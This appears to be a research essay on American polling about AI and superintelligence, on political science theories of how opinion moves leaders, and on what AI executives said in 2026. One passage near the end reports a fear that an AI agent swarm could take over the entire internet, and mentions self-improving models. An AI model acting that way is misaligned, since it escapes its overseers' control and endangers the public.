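Sponsors can shape the questions and also decide which results to publicise. AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) states that the institute works to educate the public about the need for oversight to reduce "the catastrophic risks posed by superintelligence", and names a sister organisation that lobbies for such oversight. This is a reason to read the institute's questions closely, which is possible because it publishes them in full. It is reassuring that a Republican-aligned sponsor also found a majority for limits, with almost no difference between the parties.

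Some changes in wording make little difference. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, each respondent read one of three versions of a statement, which said that "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" needed careful management. The term used did not affect their answers, according to an appendix published by the Centre for the Governance of AI. The options a question offers seem to matter more than its name for the technology.

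Reader polls have a worse problem than wording, because the respondents choose themselves. Live Science's *There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle* reports 1,787 responses to a question about whether AI should be allowed to surpass human intelligence. Of these respondents, 46% wanted to stop development immediately and another 30% wanted to delay it until safeguards exist. The article calls public opinion "sharply divided", although 76% wanted to stop or wait. These figures are weak evidence of what the public thinks, because the respondents were readers of a science website who came across an article on AI endangering humanity and cared enough to click. The poll had more respondents than the AI Policy Institute's survey, but a larger sample does not correct for self-selection.

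### The poll on the Sanders and Casar bill

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. A week later, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters by Data for Progress, a progressive polling group. In the article's paraphrase, 68% supported a proposal for a temporary pause on advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence.

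The paraphrase is close to the sponsors' summary. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, said the pause would last until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Voters could therefore support the bill for the pause, because they mainly want such rules, or for the ban, because they want superintelligence never to exist. The 68% includes both groups, along with people who like one part and tolerate the other.

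This makes the result compatible with the much smaller shares who, when offered milder options, chose "never" in the Future of Life Institute's survey or a ban over standards in June. The bill was also only a week old, so most respondents must have been reacting to a few lines of description. Sanders and Casar can fairly say that their proposal sounds good to most voters, but the poll does not show that most want a permanent ban or would still support the bill after hearing its opponents.

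But opponents' arguments do not always change the outcome. When the University of Maryland asked about a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, between 60% and 64% found the arguments against it convincing, and between 74% and 81% found the arguments for it convincing, so at least a third of respondents must have found arguments on both sides convincing. In the end, 74% favoured the treaty. A similar exercise on superintelligence would be more informative than another poll that gives a one-sided description.

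### Concern is not the same as salience

Far more people have opinions about AI than consider it a top problem. Every month Gallup (2026) asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?", without giving them a list of answers. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, the category for the advancement of computers and technology stood at 1% or less up to the autumn of 2026.

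A low figure partly reflects the method, because most people who worry that AI will take their job probably answer "jobs" or "the economy". But AI also ranks low when pollsters include it in a list of issues. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last of 13 issues that people said they cared about. A new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had opposed in his failed run for Congress, commissioned the poll. He would have had reason to want AI to rank higher, which makes the result more credible.

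In a survey of 3,008 registered voters, The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) found that 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Since 25% expected extinction without ranking AI that highly, only about 2% did both. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction treated AI as a top issue, hardly more than the 6% of voters in general. Rounding makes these shares imprecise, but expecting extinction seems to add almost nothing to the importance that voters give AI.

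"Don't care" is too strong, since an issue can matter a great deal and still come third. Some respondents may have said "likely" to express unease, without expecting to die. Others may expect it but think nothing can be done, as many of Live Science's commenters did. It is also hard to vote on an issue when the candidates agree about it or do not mention it.

At the November midterms, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). AI did reach voters as a local issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that exit polls found big majorities opposed the building of data centres in their community. Data centres have an advantage over superintelligence as a political issue because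 each has a specific location and a local official can refuse it permission.

Voters can quickly come to care more about an issue, though. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, compares AI with abortion. Polls showed that ending the national right to abortion would be unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended it in 2022. On that view, today's low rankings mean politicians can ignore AI for now, but they are a poor guide to how voters would react to a disaster.

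### What survives a change of wording

A claim about what the public wants is fairly safe if it still has a majority under the least favourable reasonable wording. The 2025 and 2026 polls give these ranges for American adults or voters:

| Claim | Highest figure | Lowest figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies need more outside oversight | 86% (Quinnipiac) | 57% (Demand Progress) |
| AI is moving too fast | 64% (AP-NORC) | about 50% (Gold) |
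| The law should halt more advanced AI, at least for now | 68% (Data for Progress) | 21% (AI Policy Institute) |
| AI might end humanity | 73% concerned that it could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac) | 27% think it likely (The Argument) |

The demand for oversight passes this test, with support in both parties and in polls whose sponsors have different politics. The belief that AI is moving too fast only just passes. It is safer to say that very few Americans want it to go faster, since between 2% and 8% of respondents chose "too slow" in the 2026 polls. "Most Americans want a ban" fails, because the majority appears only when polls don't offer standards as an option. "Most Americans expect AI to destroy humanity" also fails.

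Two surveys found 64% and 82% support for the view that companies should not build superintelligence until they can show it is safe or controllable. The question that produced the lower figure also offered milder options. Both surveys' sponsors campaign on the dangers of AI, so a poll from a neutral organisation would be valuable. The June survey compared standards only with a ban on everything beyond today's systems. Pollsters have not yet offered voters a choice between standards and a halt only to smarter-than-human AI, which is closer to the choice legislators face.

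## How public opinion can change what powerful people say

Most Americans tell pollsters that companies should hold off on superintelligence, but few rank AI among the issues they care about most. Political scientists disagree about how much a view like that influences people in power. Some find that politicians follow public opinion. Others find that politicians study it mainly to choose their words, or that the public takes its views from politicians. Their evidence comes from issues such as defence budgets, health care and company takeovers, so applying it to AI takes some guesswork, especially for company leaders, who don't stand for election.

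### Politicians who look ahead to the next election

*Dynamic Representation* (Stimson, Mackuen and Erikson, 1995) describes two ways in which public opinion can change policy. Voters can replace the people in office with others who then make different policy. Politicians already in office can also anticipate how current opinion will affect their next election and adjust policy beforehand, which the researchers call rational anticipation. The researchers measured how liberal policy was in the House, the Senate, the presidency and the Supreme Court. All four responded to changes in public opinion, though the strength and route of the response varied.

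They measured the public's overall policy preference. A government can follow that preference and still ignore the public on a particular issue, especially one that voters consider as low a priority as AI.

The main objection, set out in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* (Lee, Moretti and Butler, 2004), is that candidates who promise to moderate have every reason to vote according to their own convictions once elected. Voters therefore discount the promise, and candidates gain little by making it. Voters then merely choose between two fixed sets of policies. The paper's evidence from the US House favoured this view.

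Company heads don't face voters, but they deal with politicians who do. If politicians respond strongly to the opinion they anticipate from voters, a developer that sees opposition growing would expect a tougher Congress and start making concessions before any law passes or any seat changes hands. If Lee and colleagues are right, sitting politicians will not change their positions, and a developer with money to spend would do better to influence who gets elected.

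### Using polls to choose the words

In 1998 nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed impeaching President Bill Clinton, and the House impeached him anyway. In *Politicians Don't Pander*, Jacobs and Shapiro treat this as an extreme case of a common pattern in which politicians act against public opinion. As the parties moved apart from the mid-1970s, politicians gained more from pleasing activists and donors and less from pleasing the average voter. They still wanted to be re-elected, so they used polls and focus groups to find words that would make their own policies sound acceptable, a practice Jacobs and Shapiro call "crafted talk". Its main technique is to remind people of a worry they already have, as Republicans did when they talked about "big government" to draw on the public's unease about government.

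Jacobs and Shapiro base this on detailed studies of Clinton's health care plan and of the Republican Congress that followed. *Another nail in democracy's coffin* reports their broader finding that, on social security, health care, welfare and crime, Congress agreed with the public 67% of the time in the late 1980s and 36% of the time in the 1990s. They allow one exception, the run-up to a presidential election, when politicians move towards the average voter.

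Crafted talk often fails. Support for Clinton's plan fell by about 20 points in under a year, partly because its opponents had the easier job of making people nervous about change. *Do politicians pander?* argues that such cases show public opinion constraining politicians more than Jacobs and Shapiro admit. It adds that politicians may be able to ignore the public largely because voters know so little about policy.

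A developer that relied on crafted talk would respond to growing opposition by polling more and changing its wording. It might talk about curing diseases and keeping humans in control without changing its training schedule. It would also put more effort into raising doubts about proposed laws than into promoting superintelligence, because doubt is easier to spread. One such doubt, that China might take the lead, has already shifted opinion in a survey.

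### Demand that falls as policy catches up

A thermostat calls for heat while a room is too cold and stops once it is warm enough. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, argued that the public treats policy in much the same way. In a thermostatic response, demand for more of a policy falls as government supplies more of it. The formula is

R = P* − P

where P* is the level of policy the public prefers, P is the actual level and R is the demand for more. A poll that asks whether government is doing "too little" or "too much" measures R. Its result can therefore change because people changed their minds or because the policy changed.

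As an invented example, suppose AI rules range from 0 (none) to 10 (a total ban). Of 100 voters, 15 prefer level 2, 40 prefer level 5 and 45 prefer level 8. If they line up by preferred level, the voters in the middle want level 5, so P* is 5.

| Actual level of rules (P) | Demand for more (R = 5 − P) | Voters who want stricter rules | Voters who want looser rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 100 | 0 |
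| 4 | 1 | 85 | 15 |
| 6 | −1 | 45 | 55 |

As the rules rise from level 1 to level 6, the share of voters calling for stricter ones falls from 100% to 45%, even though no voter's preference has changed. A journalist who saw only the polls might report that the public had become less keen on AI regulation. If an accident then persuaded the 40 middle voters to prefer level 8, P* would rise to 8 and the number wanting stricter rules would rise to 85, this time because voters had changed their minds.

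Wlezien tested the idea on American opinion about federal spending from 1977 to 1991. He measured opinion on defence as the share of people who said the government spent too little minus the share who said it spent too much. He used dislike of the Soviet Union as a proxy for how much defence spending people wanted. Each 1% that Congress added to the defence budget, after inflation, lowered this balance by about 2.7 points. For social programmes the drop was only 0.18 points, and people reacted mostly to total social spending and hardly at all to individual programmes' budgets. He found no reliable reaction to spending on crime, foreign aid or space, and suggests that the public takes in little information about those budgets.

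The theory's main weakness when applied to AI is that Congress sets no yearly figure for AI safety, and few voters could say what the present rules are. Voters can react only to what they believe the government has done, so a well-publicised announcement might reduce demand for action as much as a law would. Politicians are also slow to respond to public opinion. Wlezien found that American preferences drifted in a conservative direction through the 1970s and a liberal one through the 1980s. They would have stayed fairly level if the government had responded promptly.

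The formula also affects how to read polls about the pace of AI development. People who say AI is moving "too fast" are comparing its actual pace with the pace they want. When development accelerates, more people may give that answer even if nobody has turned against AI.

A developer that took the thermostatic model of public opinion seriously would welcome a modest, visible law once opposition had built up, because the law would ease some of the public pressure and give the developer less reason to make further concessions. Politicians who scrapped existing rules could expect demand for regulation to rise again.

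### Leaders who supply the opinion

On unfamiliar issues, many people may have no preference until a leader provides one. An elite cue is a signal from a trusted leader or party about what to think on such an issue. John Zaller built a theory of public opinion around these cues in his 1992 book, *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. In his theory, people face more issues than they can follow, so they accept the positions of leaders they trust, and when a pollster calls they report whatever is at the top of their minds. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise two patterns that result. People who follow politics closely are the most likely to support leaders' view when leaders agree, and are the most divided when leaders disagree.

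Twenty years later, Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, defended the core of the theory with data from a 2008 survey of registered voters. Among well-informed people who wanted to stay in Iraq, 89% did not support government action on global warming, compared with 37% of those who wanted to pull out. The war has no obvious bearing on the climate, so many of these people had probably taken both positions from their party. Zaller conceded that they might instead have reasoned their way to both from shared values. He put more weight on work by Gabriel Lenz, who found that presidents and candidates can change their supporters' minds on major issues. But Lenz also found that opinions adopted this way have little effect on how people vote.

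Zaller's most damaging objection to his own book is that leaders choose their cues partly by guessing what the public will want. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy believed that voters would vote him out if he let South Vietnam fall to communism, although polls showed no deep public commitment to preventing this. He was acting on latent opinion, which polls may miss but which can become powerful later. Concern about AI could be latent in the same way. *Limits of Elite Influence on Public Opinion* objects instead that opinion in the months before the Iraq war did not follow the pattern Zaller's theory predicts, which suggests that people can sometimes weigh information without a party's help.

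If cues drive opinion, a developer facing growing opposition would look for trusted people to speak on its behalf. It would struggle to persuade the public itself, since most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies. If it won over the leaders of only one party, that party's supporters would come to view superintelligence more favorably, while the other party's supporters might become more opposed to it. The split would appear first among people who follow politics closely.

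### Experiments on cues about AI

The cleanest test would be to tell a randomly chosen group of people where a named leader stands on superintelligence, then compare their views with those of people who weren't told. The closest experiments do only part of this.

Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, told some Americans about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republican ones. They then asked participants what they thought of the parties, whether regulation should put safety or innovation first, and whether they supported an immediate halt to the development of powerful AI. Learning about the deception did not significantly lower people's opinion of the party responsible, even among its opponents, but it did raise support for stricter regulation, including a halt. People seem to have blamed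 the technology more than the politicians. However, the experiment presented the parties as users of AI and not as sources of advice about it, so it provides little evidence about whether supporters would follow their party's position on AI.

The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* showed US voters quotations about AI from Sam Altman and other public figures, with the names removed. This can identify the most appealing words, which would be useful to anyone trying to win support for a position they already hold. Measuring how much the speaker mattered would have required showing the names to some of the voters, such as half of them.

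Other studies compare the views of each party's supporters without an experiment. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) surveyed Germans and Americans about four kinds of limits on what AI systems produce, including safety measures and reducing bias. Supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats were more likely than other parties' supporters to want all four, in line with what leaders of those parties say. The parties may have persuaded their supporters or attracted people who already held these views.

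Some evidence suggests that the second explanation matters in the United States. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, a study of state legislators, notes that early AI policymaking there appeared bipartisan. But *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which used surveys from 2022 and 2023, found that Republican officials were already less willing than Democrats to support regulating AI. Their general attitudes to regulation could explain that gap without any cue about AI.

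### Issues that few people are watching

Companies have most influence over the rules on matters that voters ignore. Culpepper (2012) writes in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, a chapter of his book *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". His main case was the rules on who controls companies, which matter greatly to managers but hardly at all to most voters. According to *Quiet politics* (2011), a discussion of the book, managers' two most effective tools are strong lobbying and the deference that legislators and reporters show to their expertise. Political parties could develop their own expertise, but Culpepper argues that they have little reason to do so, or to confront managers, when it will win them few votes.

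Press coverage can weaken business's influence by convincing politicians that voters are paying attention, but business can still win. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) reviews a decade of "noisy" politics, in which populist parties attacked experts and elites. Swiss business lost popular votes on immigration and executive pay despite being united on both, but won one on an inheritance tax by persuading people that the tax would put small and medium-sized firms out of business. Business is weaker still when it is divided. After the financial crisis, when the British government made clear that it would impose harsh reforms on large banks, each bank began to push for terms that suited itself.

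Some critics of Culpepper's theory argue that businesses use money to win even the disputes that the public follows closely, while others argue that voters ultimately decide economic policy. Culpepper replies that voters have limited attention and can discipline politicians on only a few issues at a time. He also accepts that, whether or not the public is paying attention, governments may go easy on a company whose investment they need, as Ireland has with American technology firms.

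How much attention the public pays to superintelligence may matter more to AI developers than how many people oppose it. Even if 80% of the public disliked superintelligence, a developer could keep settling the rules with officials in private as long as few people voted on the issue. Once it became a leading issue, the developer would have to argue its case in public and make some concessions, and it might break with its rivals to get better terms. Data centres already get more public attention than superintelligence, so developers will probably make concessions on them first.

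### Why a company that faces no voters may still respond

Public opinion affects a company through people who can harm its business. Customers can switch to a rival, and recruits can take a job elsewhere. Investors may fear that public anger will lead to laws that reduce profits. A town can refuse a permit for a data centre, and a legislature can regulate the whole industry.

These people pass on the public's views imperfectly. A developer's best customers are less gloomy about AI than the public, so they probably put less pressure on the developer than polls suggest. Residents who object to a data centre often worry about noise and electricity bills, and a company can address those complaints without changing what it says or does about superintelligence. The threat of regulation is best suited to conveying the public's wish for safety, and it is the form of pressure that economists have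 studied in most detail.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled how firms can hold off a law by restraining themselves. Their example is pollution, and the model has three stages. Firms first decide how much to cut pollution voluntarily. Consumers see the cuts and decide whether to organise and lobby for a law, in which case the firms lobby back and the government sets a rule. Finally, the firms produce and sell their goods. In simplified form, consumers stay out of politics when

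U(v) ≥ U(v + m) − c

where v is the voluntary cut, m is the further cut that a law would require, c is the cost of campaigning and U measures how well off consumers are. Firms can forestall a law by making v just large enough that fighting for the rest is not worth the trouble.

Firms are most likely to restrain themselves voluntarily when campaigning for regulation is moderately expensive. If it costs too much, no one will campaign and firms have no need to act. If it costs very little, firms would have to give up so much to prevent a campaign that they would rather risk a law. Between these extremes, a greater threat of regulation brings more restraint. Maxwell and colleagues found support for this in US releases of 17 toxic chemicals, which fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992 although no regulation required it. Releases were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups.

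In the model, consumers generally gain when firms act first, because they get cleaner production without paying for a campaign. But the model assumes the voluntary cut is binding. An AI developer can drop a promise once the campaign for a law has died down, leaving the public with neither.

Voluntary measures by companies seem to weaken campaigns for stricter laws. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest environmental programmes by companies made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter laws, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. If AI works the same way, a developer that feared a law would try to get its rivals to sign the same pledge, as several did at the White House in September. It would make the pledge only as strict as needed to satisfy potential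 campaigners, and would let it lapse if the threat of a law faded.

### Telling the accounts apart

A more cautious speech is consistent with nearly all these theories, so we need other evidence to tell them apart. The best evidence is a commitment that requires whoever makes it to give up money, time or freedom of action. The table shows what to expect from a developer under each theory as opposition grows.

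| Theory | When the developer changes | What it says in private | Costly commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipating elections (Stimson and colleagues) | Before elections and votes on bills | Much the same as in public | Yes, if it expects a hostile Congress |
| Crafted talk (Jacobs and Shapiro) | After new polling | Still pursues its original policy | Few or none |
| Thermostatic response (Wlezien) | Before a law, then relaxes once it passes | Discusses how much law would satisfy people | Fewer after the law than before it |
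| Elite cues (Zaller) | Before the public does | Looks for trusted people to speak for it | None that opinion explains |
| Quiet politics (Culpepper) | When voters and the press start paying attention | Asks for more than it would defend in public | Only once the issue is prominent |
| Forestalling a law (Maxwell and colleagues) | When a law becomes likely | Resists anything stricter than its own pledge | Just enough to prevent the law |

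The same tests work for politicians. If the public wants limits on AI, a senator who follows public opinion will both speak and vote for them, while one who practises crafted talk may speak for them and then vote against them. A senator who supplies cues will take a position before his party's supporters do.

Outsiders could settle many of these questions if they knew what was said in private, but they rarely do except through lobbying records, leaks and court cases. Commitments that require a sacrifice are easier to observe, but harder to interpret. For example, a company that delays a new model loses time, but it may have needed the delay to fix a technical fault.

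### When warnings create the fear

A rise in public fear before a developer calls for caution can be misleading evidence that opinion changed what the developer said, because the developer's own earlier warnings may have caused the fear (a problem known as reverse causation). Suppose the head of an AI company warns that the technology could kill everyone, public fear rises, and a year later he calls for a slowdown. Anyone who compared only the polls and the second speech would conclude that he was responding to public opinion, and would miss that his first warning had helped to shape it.

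Warnings can change people's estimates of the danger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended an event at Harvard University about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 20% lowered it.

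Most people know little about the subject, so many could be open to the same kind of persuasion. But the people at Harvard chose to attend, and they were already far more worried than Americans in general. They also spent the event hearing and discussing the arguments, whereas most people see only a headline. An executive's warning probably affects a typical voter much less, and the effect may not last.

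Maxwell and colleagues faced a similar problem, because people may join conservation groups in response to pollution. They first predicted each state's membership from its other features, then compared pollution with the predicted membership. A study of AI developers would need something that raises public pressure on them but that their own statements could not have caused. Election dates are one candidate, since the law fixes them years in advance. If developers became more cautious before each election and bolder after it, their earlier warnings could not easily explain the pattern. Americans have held only one national election since company heads made their loudest calls for a slowdown, which is too few to show such a pattern.

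## What heads of AI companies have said about superintelligence

Heads of AI companies were warning about superintelligence before pollsters took much interest in it. In 2024 and 2025, as Americans grew more pessimistic about AI, these executives mostly talked about its potential benefits, and in 2026 they began to ask for a slowdown. Their broad message has not followed the polls. But some of their wording has changed in ways that look like a response to unpopularity, and Sam Altman has come close to admitting this.

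### Warnings and promises before 2026

In October 2014 Elon Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI developers were "summoning the demon". Four months later Altman, then an investor in start-ups, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. The two men helped found OpenAI in December 2015. When they gave these warnings, they had no AI product to sell and very little public opinion to follow. If the warnings affected the public, they did so as elite cues on a question most people had never considered.

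The warnings returned in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI widely known. In May Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the technology could "go quite wrong" and asked for a federal agency to license the most powerful models. Critics suspected that licences would help OpenAI by burdening smaller competitors. Two weeks later Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. None of the three offered to slow down, although Americans were already telling pollsters that they wanted AI development to slow. Musk had signed an open letter in March asking for a six-month pause in training, and he launched his own AI company, xAI, in July.

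The optimistic essays began in September 2024, when Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Amodei followed in October with *Machines of Loving Grace*, which predicted cures for most diseases. He wrote that he had said little about AI's benefits until then partly because company heads who promote them can sound like propagandists. In June 2025, Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building superintelligence, according to AI News (2025).

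In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta promised "personal superintelligence", which would help people pursue their own goals, and contrasted it with plans to automate all valuable work centrally. In November Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced a "humanist superintelligence" that would always serve people. Both men kept the goal of superintelligence but added a word that addressed a common worry, about concentrated power in Zuckerberg's case and loss of control in Suleyman's. This is consistent with crafted talk, but neither company is known to have tested its slogan on the public, and both had business reasons to want one. Zuckerberg was hiring researchers away from other companies at great expense, and Microsoft had just renegotiated its contract with OpenAI so that it could pursue such systems independently.

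### Unpopularity becomes a subject

Amodei resumed his warnings in January 2026 with a 38-page essay that called the arrival of such powerful AI a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In February, Altman told a summit that early superintelligence could be only a couple of years away, and that the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency to coordinate AI. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) also quotes him as saying that regulation is urgently needed.

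A month later he told an infrastructure summit held by the investment firm BlackRock that "AI is not very popular in the U.S. right now." In *AI has a PR problem*, the newsletter writer saanyaojha cites the remark alongside an NBC News poll from the same month, in which 26% of registered voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. This is one of the few times the head of an AI company is on record acknowledging the polls.

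On 6 April OpenAI's Sam Altman argued that superintelligence was so big that it needed a "New Deal". In *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026), critics called OpenAI's policy ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Later that month Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked people to tone down their talk about AI, some of which he called "not necessarily responsible". Fortune (2026) blamed dramatic claims about lost jobs for part of the backlash, but noted that the same claims may help justify AI companies' high valuations. Executives may therefore find it hard to impress investors without frightening voters.

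On 23 April, Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) described the companies' message as get on the train or get left behind, and predicted that they might regret it once they sold shares to the public. The summer's speeches were much more alarming rather than milder, which suggests that Lehane's request had not set the tone for the industry.

### Anthropic's "option" and the employees' statement

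Anthropic had warned about AI's dangers before, but on 4 June it questioned how fast AI was being developed. *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025, because AI was doing a growing share of the work. It concluded that the world should have the "option" to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most capable AI, and suggested the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. All the leading companies would have to take part, and each would need a credible way to show that it had slowed down.

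Anthropic did not offer to slow down alone. In *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported two criticisms of its call for a slowdown. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa did not believe that the call was genuine, and thought a slowdown impossible because "Elon Musk would never slow down". Others saw the call as a business strategy. Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares only days earlier, soon after investors had valued it at close to $1 trillion, and a warning that its models might soon build their successors also implies that the models are very capable.

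Public opinion is a poor explanation for the date of Anthropic's June essay, because Americans' views of AI had barely moved since March. It does not explain the essay's subject either. Eight days after the essay, Anthropic (2026) published a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans carried out in November and December 2025, so the company probably knew the main results when it wrote the essay. The most common fear was losing jobs to AI (64%), followed by becoming mentally dependent on it (56%). If Anthropic had chosen its subject from this survey, it would have written about work instead of machines that design other machines. Several of Amodei's essays do open with the most common hope, curing diseases, but he was already promising cures in 2024, a year before the survey.

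In July the demand spread to other companies. On 28 July, Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers had signed a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories, who later numbered 1,171, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI research. They wrote that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They wanted "society at large" to have the option of buying time, but said nothing about what the public wanted.

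Many of the signatories were company leaders, although the statement looks like staff pressing their bosses. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and several of Anthropic's founders. These leaders were using the statement to press governments and one another. It may have put more pressure on Altman and Zuckerberg, whose senior scientists had publicly endorsed a position that their companies had not taken.

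In a podcast interview on the day the statement appeared, Altman said that companies might have to pace AI development so that society had time to "harden". ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the statement and that Meta declined to comment. Altman had recently said that the singularity, the point at which AI starts to advance faster than people can follow, had arrived and was "awesome for the world".

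OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face hack the week before probably contributed to the change by making people readier to sign. But the organisers had probably started before the disclosure, because collecting more than a thousand signatures across rival companies takes time.

### Altman blames the message

In August, Altman said on a podcast hosted by David Senra that AI developers had "not as a field done a very good job" of explaining the benefits of AI or how to reduce its harms, despite years of talk about extinction and vanishing jobs. He mocked the usual pitch as "dear peasants, we will bequeath upon you these gifts". He would prefer to promise people "more power and personal freedom", including a boom in small businesses. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026) notes that many listeners took his remarks as a criticism of Amodei.

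Altman's remarks are the clearest case of crafted talk among the statements made in 2026. He attributed the public's fear to bad explanation and proposed a better explanation, but he did not propose building anything different. His promise of personal power also resembled the one Zuckerberg had made a year earlier. The timing fits this reading too. On 21 August, three days before the newspaper covered Altman's remarks, *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that scepticism about AI had passed a symbolic threshold for the first time in a Pew poll. He may have recorded the remarks earlier, so the poll may not have prompted them, but he had known since at least March that AI was unpopular.

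Some listeners replied that the public understood the offer and was rejecting it. Surveys give that reply some support, since Americans who scored well on Bryson Gillette's test of AI knowledge were more opposed to superhuman AI. Hannah Wong, who used to run communications at OpenAI, blamed the form of the message. *'Stop with the manifestos', OpenAI's former communications director says* (Combs, 2026) reports that she told AI companies to stop writing manifestos and show people how their products could improve lives. Amodei published a manifesto of nearly 4,000 words less than three weeks later.

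### The September calls to slow down

By 2 September Altman was giving alarming warnings again. He told Allen that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody" and that progress on safety would now set the pace of releases. He seemed aware that this might frighten people, adding that he did not want to "go too doomer". At an international summit the same day, he introduced the phrases "the pragmatic centrists", for OpenAI's avoidance of both blind optimism and doomerism, and "on team humanity", for its view that people and not AI should run the future. He had also told the journalist Alex Heath that he wanted people to see OpenAI as the most responsible company.

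The following week Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives". Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, describes him as the latest of several insiders to leave with a warning. She uses the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" and "voice". People who stay have access and influence, while those who leave can speak freely but may seem to be excusing their own part in the work.

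OpenAI published its own proposals that week. Lehane wrote that the company would back international rules on when to slow or halt AI development, even if models then improved more slowly. Then on Saturday 12 September, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, and Altman backed him the same day. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement between competitors.

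Amodei's essay contains the best evidence that he wasn't following public opinion. He wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time about controlling stronger ones. By 2026, he thought, models had become a "gold mine" of such lessons, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one at OpenAI might be able to take over the entire internet. A majority of the public wanted a slowdown in both years, but Amodei's view of the technology changed in between.

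Attention to the subject had grown, however. If Culpepper is right that companies give way only once voters take notice, a majority that they ignored in 2023 could have become a threat by 2026. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar had announced their bill to ban superintelligence nine days before the essay. The theory that companies restrain themselves to forestall a law does not quite fit Amodei, because he asked governments to impose his first step on his rivals. But a developer might well welcome a moderate law as protection against a ban. The Hugging Face incident, Coxon's resignation and the bill came so close together that dates alone cannot distinguish a response to danger from a response to attention.

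Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Altman matched the offer within hours. Rivalry explains the speed of Altman's reply better than polls can, because poll results don't change that quickly. A developer that wants a reputation for responsibility cannot easily let a competitor appear more responsible, which is roughly what Amodei means by a "race to the top".

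Zuckerberg faced the same public, Congress and news as Amodei and Altman. But he pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), so public pressure was not enough to make a company head call for one. Amodei and Altman also disagreed with President Trump, who opposed slowing down, so they were not simply saying what the government wanted to hear.

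Altman gave his own reasons to slow down in an interview published on 15 September. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that he called the Hugging Face hack OpenAI's biggest wake-up call. He was also surprised by how soon one of OpenAI's models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in the mathematics of fluids. He welcomed that many more people were now "grappling with the issues", but did not mention polls as a reason to slow down.

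### One speaker and two audiences

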